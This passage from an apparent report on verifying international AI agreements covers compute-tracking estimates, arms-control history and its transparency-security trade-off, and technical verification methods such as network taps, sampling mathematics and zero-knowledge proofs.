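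The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic. It expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how much compute each side assumes the violator has. Gan assumes the violator secretly runs its entire former programme on a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, a violator has only the chips it hid at the start, because inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to an audited site.

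Gan's equation for near equals gives an answer similar to the AI Futures Project's if the violator has so little to work with. The table shows how long a hidden programme would take to make 12 months of full-speed progress if it had to do all the research itself.

| Hidden compute, as a share of a full-speed programme's research compute | If the hidden stock doubles every six months | If it never grows |
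|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.2 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |

A five-year pause is safe in only one of the four cases. Plan A needs inspectors to find almost all existing chips and keep new ones from going missing. Epoch AI could place only 15% of chips in a known building, though it had no power to demand records or enter a site.

Publishing research could also help a hidden programme, because it would not have to do all the work itself. The plan is meant to limit this by relying more on additional chips than on better algorithms, since a violator can copy an algorithm but not a chip. Alexander acknowledges that this protection is temporary. If algorithms and chips improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous system, no inspectorate could find every site it would need to check.

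### Lengthening the window

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because the violator's compute grows. Without that growth, it would stay as long as it was on the first day. Governments could stop the growth by capping the total number of chips, or by allowing more chips but preventing a violator from using them.

Kokotajlo prefers the second approach, and is worried about open collapse as well as secret cheating. If the agreement broke down after compute had grown 10 or 100 times, the race would resume much faster than before. That growth would take 20 or 40 months at Gan's rate. Kokotajlo therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new centres, or the centres could be built in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war, with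 American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Losing these centres might return both sides to roughly where they began, although they would keep whatever they had learned about algorithms. The plan also requires each government to let its rival hold the power to destroy a valuable part of its economy. The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at only 5% to 20%.

A faster response helps too. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a programme, officials need two to agree on what they found, and the leader needs three more to restart. Eight months is just quick enough if the cheating began in month 12, but almost a month too slow if it began in month 18. Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand on what evidence justifies which response. The leader could also keep its researchers and chips ready to restart, but this would leave it ready to cheat as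 well.

Slowing the spread of knowledge also gives the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. This is a reason to guard research, but doing so conflicts with the openness that Plan A relies on to speed up safety work and expose violations.

In Gan's main example, cheaper monitoring makes more difference than any other change, and the equipment may not cost much. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware for Plan A at less than $10 billion, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. But a government also has to consider what inspectors might learn about its military and its companies, which Gan leaves out.

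## What arms control shows about monitoring between rivals

Long before anyone proposed inspecting data centres, governments worried about what inspectors might learn. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a full ban would have required inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required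 inspectors.

### Four treaties

Four other agreements show what happened under different kinds of checking.

| Treaty | What it limited | How parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| SALT I (1972) | American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites, no inspectors | Both sides broadly kept to the limits but added warheads |
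| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, and intelligence throughout | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the United States later accused Russia of building a new one, and the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, backed by limits on trade with non-members | Use of the chemicals fell by nearly 99%, despite illegal production in China |

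*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, so states are supposed to resolve their suspicions by consulting one another. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

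According to Finke, no country has ever used the convention's exit clause, which requires only three months' notice. A violator has little reason to leave a treaty when nobody can check compliance. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, Russia accuses the United States, and no inspector can determine whether the accusations are true.

SALT I worked without inspectors because it limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Most were concrete silos, which are large and don't move, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries added thousands. A treaty that relied on counting data centres from orbit would leave a similar gap, because satellite images can't show what the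 chips are computing.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could lose track of them. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, but their right to visit expired in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and, according to American officials, went on to deploy the missile. Baker counts the INF Treaty's verification system among the strongest for nuclear treaties, and he finds no known major failure in that group. The few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, were all discovered.

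The Montreal Protocol relies on countries to report their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it restricts trade in them with countries that have not joined. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* names the protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty, though it claims only that governments have done similar things before. The protocol is a weak precedent for rivals in a race, because substitutes for the chemicals were available and a secret stock of them offered no military advantage.

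Of the three weapons treaties, the one that nobody could check also had the largest secret violation. That supports the view that rivals need assurance, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of verification from the effect of the type of weapon. Governments may find it easier to agree on verification for weapons that are hard to hide.

### After a violation comes to light

After Russia's missile was detected, the United States spent five years on protests and threats before leaving the treaty, and Russia kept the missile. Iran's secret nuclear programme took even longer to resolve. An opposition group exposed it in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. A deal came only in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations, and the United States abandoned it three years later. Wasil and colleagues report that Syria lost certain rights and privileges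 under the Chemical Weapons Convention for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections.

Governments may also decline to use their inspection rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever gone through with one.

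Inspections can also end for reasons unrelated to cheating. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Six months later, it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but they could no longer fully check each other's compliance.

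Violations ended sooner when the violator wanted something from its accusers or had little to lose by stopping. The Soviet Union gave up its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk when it wanted a new arms treaty, and the Chinese government had no strategic reason to protect factories making CFC-11. A government close to a decisive lead in AI would have much more to lose by stopping. Even at Krasnoyarsk, demolition began about 16 months after the American ultimatum, and a delay that long would be too late to stop a secret training run that takes 87 days.

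### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to let rivals inspect them because the access that proves compliance can also help the rival in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, and use it to explain why states run expensive arms races when both sides could often reach the same outcome more cheaply by negotiating. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

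In the model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Using invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 100 in total, to be divided between them. Without a deal, each would end up with 45, because conflict or an arms race would waste 10. If the first state armed successfully, it could expect 85. Trying to arm reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period.

The reward that a deal can offer for compliance, S, is at most the 10 that the two states save. A violator loses this reward if its arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about it. It also loses the reward if the attempt fails but its rival notices. If λ is the chance of success and τ the chance that the rival notices an attempt, then, leaving out a small adjustment for delay, cheating doesn't pay when

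[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

G is the violator's gain from arming compared with having no deal, here 85 − 45 = 40, and k is the cost of arming. In words, the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it must be at least the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming.

In the example, the right-hand side is 10% × 40 − 1 = 3. A violator must therefore face at least a 30% chance of losing its reward of 10, so its rival must notice at least 22% of attempts. If spies and satellites alone can detect that many, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I. Otherwise the first state has to admit the other's inspectors or provide some other access.

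That access creates another condition. The watching state might use what it learns to attack, or to arm more effectively. The state under inspection might expel the inspectors and then arm openly. A deal is possible only if

value to the watching state of exploiting what it has learned + value to the other state of expelling the inspectors and arming ≤ total value of peace

Expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 10% × 85 + 90% × 45 − 1, or 48, to the inspected state. The two states have only 100 to share, so the deal fails if the watching state could expect more than 52 from a conflict. If inspections raised the watching state's prospects from 45 to 55, the two states would need 103 between them to accept the deal.

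| Chance that arming succeeds in one period | Least detection needed | Most that the watching state may expect from a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 52 |
| 20% | 63% | 48 |

A weapon that a state can build quickly is therefore harder to control. Inspectors have to see more, but a smaller gain to the watching state from what they see is enough to make the deal collapse. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect an experienced nuclear state to need closer monitoring than a beginner. They also expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a country that already has a hundred.

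They conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that the total value to be shared is fixed and that a race only wastes some of it. But an AI race might also create wealth or medical advances that restraint would delay. In Aarne and Petrie's model, where winning a race can be worth more than keeping the agreement, even instant detection sometimes fails. Solving the espionage problem would remove one obstacle to an AI agreement, but a government that expected to gain enough from racing would still refuse.

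### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to see them, but he lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams.

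Recordings captured after the American invasion show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States was already trying to remove Saddam.

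Their interwar evidence is more persuasive, because the same governments treated different weapons differently. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and was hard to hide from spies. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because reservists could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

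Inspectors could have checked these forces, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain didn't want inspectors at home. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned how low the stocks were, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

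As early as 1951, the CIA observed in a report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The INF Treaty negotiations show how governments can ease this trade-off. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sites with stealth and radar technology.

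In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They proposed installing a sensor there to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go undetected.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that good verification tools could help bring about AI agreements, as they have with earlier international agreements. The INF sensor supports this, but Soviet leaders were also becoming more willing to accept inspections at the time.

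According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries, measured by military spending. They show that the trade-off sometimes blocked agreement in each race, so the problem arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in modern history. But the 40% figure includes all spending in the three races, so it doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also did not choose the cases at random.

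### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, have since examined why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one, so they compare technologies on two more specific properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors see more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

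| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel plants | Biotechnology, modern spacecraft |

Daley's example for the bottom right-hand corner is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. Concern about such secrets is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it wanted to protect its companies' proprietary information.

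Nuclear fuel plants are difficult to inspect for a different reason. Inspectors need close access because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, though they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets. But they also saw that inspections could give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by convincing it that West Germany was not building a bomb.

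A technology can also become easier or harder to control. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors to tell the missiles from the space rockets, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, but the different launch sites also made the missiles easier to identify from above.

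By contrast, as spacecraft became more capable, it became harder to tell which were weapons, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to show that the shuttle was harmless. By then, satellites had also become important to conventional armed forces and to business. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much. None of the talks produced a ban.

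### Applying both tests to AI

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI alongside anti-satellite weapons in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way, and verifying limits on AI would expose both military and economic secrets.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on why governments fail to coordinate, goes further. It calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable" and concludes that governments can't restrict one while permitting the other. This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI, since a model that summarises medical records can also summarise intelligence reports. It is a much weaker objection to a limit on the computation used in training, which applies whatever the model is for.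 Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses such a limit.

Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, but everyone would have lost their cars and lorries. A cap on training is far less drastic, but it would also make verification easier at some economic cost, because companies couldn't build the largest civilian models. Inspectors would still have to distinguish large training runs from serving customers, which can use the same chips.

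Governments could instead make military AI easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for military systems, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar argument by Hickey, who draws on the INF Treaty. Such standards would help only with systems that their owners had agreed to mark, because a government that wanted to hide a military model could run it on ordinary hardware without a watermark.

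AI data centres are also hard to inspect without revealing sensitive information. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

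The problem is probably not equally severe for both countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press, and for civilian-run sites with no role in security. By that reasoning, inspections of commercial data centres might be less risky for the United States than for China. The risk to the United States would grow as its armed forces and intelligence agencies came to rely on the same data centres.

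### Why better monitoring might not help

Better sensors may not solve the problem. Like the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Daley considers compute a promising thing to monitor, but he warns that even a modest agreement could run into trouble. Under the agreement he considers, the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold while both continued developing AI.

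A government that fears espionage limits what monitors can see. These limits leave doubt about whether the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more proof. That proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. AI could speed up this loop. Software that combines a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring records and electricity data might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI might extract from the data the rival stores today.

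Opponents of a nuclear test ban used technical doubt in this way during the Cold War. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this would be. Opponents assumed it would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. An agreement on compute would raise the same argument over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to catch, and how quickly.

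Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* helps to show which technologies make agreements easier and which make them harder. Better satellites make agreements easier because they need no new access to the country being monitored. When a tool does need access, the government being monitored wants proof that it collects only what the parties agreed on. That proof is hard to give if the monitoring state would have to reveal how its equipment works. Technology that helps a violator hide also makes agreements harder, since inspectors then need to see more.

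To slow the loop down, Daley, like Harack, wants monitoring tools to report whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. He also wants the inspected country to be able to check what the equipment recorded, kept and passed on, and experts from both sides to test the equipment together before their governments commit to a position. Scientists did such joint work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

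Daley argues from history and reasoning, since nobody has tried to run an AI treaty. The INF Treaty suggests that governments can escape the loop. Its negotiators moved from "anytime, anywhere" inspections to less intrusive ones, and both sides were satisfied with less certainty. Daley's warning applies most to an agreement whose opponents are strong enough to insist on near-perfect proof.

### Whether superintelligence would be different

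Katzke and Futerman reach almost the opposite conclusion from Vaynman and Volpe. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be "highly distinguishable" from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This would put it in the same category as missile silos, the best one for arms control. They also think only a well-resourced state with access to laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt such a project, and it would be too large to keep secret.

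The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Vaynman and Volpe are writing about AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman are discussing a single project that would give its owner a sudden and overwhelming military advantage. A rule against such a project could therefore be verifiable even if a rule against military AI is not. Katzke and Futerman accept, however, that a country might instead gain its advantage from AGI by spreading the technology through its economy.

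Rivals could monitor work on superintelligence only if outsiders could distinguish it from other AI work. Inspectors would know where to look if superintelligence came from a dedicated national programme with its own enormous data centre. They would have much more trouble deciding when permitted work had become forbidden if it came from the next version of a commercial model, trained on the same chips as the previous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe a rival's progress toward superintelligence than some advocates of deterrence admit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI can also advance in small laboratories and computing clusters. It suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discusses measures that build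 confidence through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

Baker is more hopeful about rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States should find it no harder to tell rivals where their data centres are. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Governments might likewise begin with a limited system for AI and strengthen it later.

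But Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's data or software. Daley says it is still a conjecture that anyone could do this reliably against a state determined to learn more.

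## What can be verified about a rival's AI development

Any system for checking what a rival's chips have done has to establish two things. The computing that the rival has declared must follow the rules, and the rival must not be doing a large amount of computing that it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, divides each of these in two, which gives inspectors four sub-goals:

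- 1A: The declarations are true, so each model and each output came about in the way the country says.
- 1B: The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- 2A: Known data centres did no large job beyond what the country declared.
- 2B: The country has no hidden data centre, and no large scattered collection of chips.

A laboratory that wanted to train past a legal cap could describe the training as something else, such as serving customers, and inspectors would have to catch this under sub-goal 1A. It could also train on chips it had reported as idle (2A) or in a building nobody knew about (2B). Sub-goal 1B covers a laboratory that reports everything honestly but hopes nobody notices that its model skipped a required safety test.

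A careful violator will choose whichever route inspectors check worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the whole system has little more than a 30% chance of catching such a violator. A violator might also break the cap with several small violations, each below the level inspectors look for. Baker and his colleagues suggest setting the detection threshold for each sub-goal at, for example, half the overall limit.

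They cover only large-scale computing, which they define as the work that thousands of top AI chips do over several months.

### Six sources of evidence

The paper describes six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle meet all four sub-goals alone, so a country that used several would have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What it records | Who has to trust what | Does it exist? |
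|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, model and data in use | The inspecting country has to trust chips that its rival operates and may have designed | Basic versions are on sale, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The inspecting country has to trust that the taps miss nothing, and its rival that they leak nothing | Ordinary taps exist, but nobody has fully worked out how to analyse the recordings |
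| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Both have to trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Sensors exist, but the analysis is partly unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | The inspecting country has to trust that staff can speak freely | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Violations that staff reveal under questioning | The inspecting country has to trust that it can spot a rehearsed lie | Could start soon |
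| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and hacking turn up | Neither rival has to trust the other, but third countries have to trust the agency | Already in use |

The features inside the chip give the clearest view, because every other method infers the chip's activity from outside. But they also rely on the chip to report on itself. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Frontier training runs also use thousands of chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several chips, although the company had suggested that its next generation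 would.

A tap on the connection between two servers would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples of the traffic. Connections between individual chips carry perhaps ten times as much, through proprietary hardware that the manufacturer would have to redesign to allow a tap.

Sensors are simpler, but power use doesn't reliably show how much computation a chip has done. Depending on the job, a chip may do from under 1% to about 90% of the useful work it is capable of. Analysts would estimate how long each declared job should have taken and compare that with how long the chips were busy. If a declared job should have kept 100,000 chips busy for 20 days and the sensors show 29 busy days, the operator has to explain the other nine. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the operator could use the equivalent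 of 10,000 chips without being detected, enough to break the cap in the earlier example within a year.

Staff can report violations that technical monitoring misses, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. Staff could also expose an attempt to defeat the technical layers, since somebody would have to tamper with the chips or the taps. A determined government could use a small, closely watched team, though, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and his colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do this engineering to report violations themselves. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

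Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider more direct methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. To find hidden computing, they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none left. Timing a chip's replies to signals from several servers could also show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. But MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 warns that a well-resourced attacker could fake the location, because current chips don't adequately protect the secret key that identifies them.

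Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate, to show that known chips aren't training a large model. A group of 128 might have fast connections internally but only a slow one to the outside. An outside link that carries one megabyte a second, about a long novel's worth of text, would be plenty for answering users. But training a model with a trillion parameters across groups might require exchanging two terabytes after each step, which would take 23 days at that speed. Newer methods of distributed training need less communication, so the limit would have to leave a wide margin. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code.

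### One request, from the cable to the verdict

More detailed rules, such as a ban on running unapproved models, require evidence about individual jobs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to collect this evidence from existing data centres without letting a foreign government read the data. Suppose American monitors are checking a Chinese data centre whose operator says it runs only approved models. (Chinese monitors would do the same in the United States.) A customer asks one of the models to summarise a contract.

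1. The request arrives on a fibre-optic cable, the only route into that group of servers. A glass splitter sends a copy of the light to a tap supplied by the Americans.
2. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the original. It sends only the hashes to the Americans. The data centre keeps the traffic.
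3. Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the traffic behind them.
4. The operators put that traffic, the model and its settings into a closed facility on the site. Computers there confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, give the model the same request and compare its new answer with the recorded one.
5. Software checks that the model is on the approved list and that the rules allow this use of it. The Americans learn that the sample passed, or which hashes look suspicious.

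The hashes prevent the data centre from inventing a more innocent record later, because the invented traffic wouldn't match them. If it had secretly used another model, the approved one would be very unlikely to produce the same summary word for word. The data centre also fails the check if it can't supply the traffic.

In the draft's design, both governments would have to trust the closed facility, but they wouldn't have to trust the same computer. According to the draft, researchers on nuclear treaties spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The facility would instead hold at least three separate systems, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third country. Each would run the whole check, and no result would leave the room unless they all agreed. The two governments would need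 to inspect together only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way cables.

Baker and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the inspecting country supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected country controls the room and limits what comes out.

Either way, very little information reaches the rival. A hash reveals nothing useful about the contract or the model. Chinese operators can recompute every hash from their own copy of the traffic to confirm that the American tap is sending nothing else. They also relay the signal through their own equipment, which removes anything hidden in its timing. An American device could still leak one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so the governments would agree to investigate if faults exceeded a set number. The closed facility is the most sensitive place, because American computers handle Chinese models and customer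 data there. But it might fill only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Re-running a computation works as evidence only if an honest data centre gets the same answer twice. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A critic of the draft objected that exact repetition would require control over every piece of software in the system, and that any update might break it. The author, who had already reproduced the exact arithmetic of one small model, Qwen3 4B, replied that operators mostly need to record a few settings and how many requests the chips processed together. The critic accepted this for models answering users, but not for training them.

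The critic's other objection is harder to answer. A computer can check an approved list with certainty, but deciding whether someone used a model for fraud or propaganda takes judgement, which the draft would leave to AI inspectors. If the inspectors examined 10,000 requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officials would face ten false alarms a day and could easily miss real violations among them.

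### How much a sample can catch

Inspectors can afford to check only a small part of what a rival does. Suppose someone has tampered with n chips so that their security features give false reports, and inspectors test a random share s of all chips. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − s. The chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Testing one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Small batches are much less useful to a violator, though, as the table shows for a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

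| Compromised H100s | Chance that inspectors catch at least one | Time the batch needs to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 290 days |

With a cap that high, sampling is best at catching the most serious violations. A rule against something that 100 chips could do in a week would need far more testing. Inspectors would have to test 3% of all chips to have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 100. A thorough test can mean taking a chip apart layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it. At $30,000 a chip, testing one in a thousand of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips this way would destroy about $600 million worth of hardware, and testing 3% would destroy about $18 billion.

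The formula holds only if the violator can't predict which chips inspectors will choose and the tests never miss a fault. If tests miss half the faults, the 63% falls to 39%. The formula also leaves out chips at secret sites.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a training run by repeating parts of it, where s is the share of the record that is false and n is the number of pieces checked. A laboratory would save regular snapshots of its model, and inspectors would repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring snapshots. With hourly snapshots, a 29-day run has 696 one-hour pieces. If the original run used 100,000 chips, repeating seven pieces takes 700,000 chip-hours. A closed facility with 1,000 similar chips could do that in another 29 days.

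For the same amount of computing, inspectors are more likely to expose a false record by checking many small pieces of it than a few large ones. If 1% of the record is false, checking seven one-hour pieces has a 7% chance of exposing it, while checking 420 one-minute pieces has more than a 98% chance. The laboratory would have to save 60 times as many snapshots to allow the shorter checks.

A laboratory might also construct a false training record that passes when inspectors repeat the training. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could require training to start from random values and use its data in a random order, and could check each snapshot for traces of the data most recently used to train it. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop every kind of forgery. Some newer training methods generate data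 as they go, so the laboratory can't shuffle it in advance.

### Proof without a closed facility

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. A data centre could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer while keeping the model and the customer's request secret, so American computers would no longer have to handle any Chinese data.

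Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The pass requires about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the same chip could do in under a second.

Sampling makes this practical. The draft describes a hypothetical data centre with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 chips (0.05%) for proofs, they could produce about 11,000 a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. Still, 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day, which is probably enough for a large propaganda campaign.

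The draft estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model a hundred times larger, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips. That estimate extrapolates from a trend measured on much smaller models. Two other problems may be harder to solve than the amount of computation. The methods work with whole numbers and don't naturally reproduce the rounding that AI chips do, and the standard methods reveal how a model is built, though not its parameters. A proof also covers only the work the data centre submits, so inspectors would still need taps to show that it had left nothing out. The draft treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they improve.

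### How soon governments could use it

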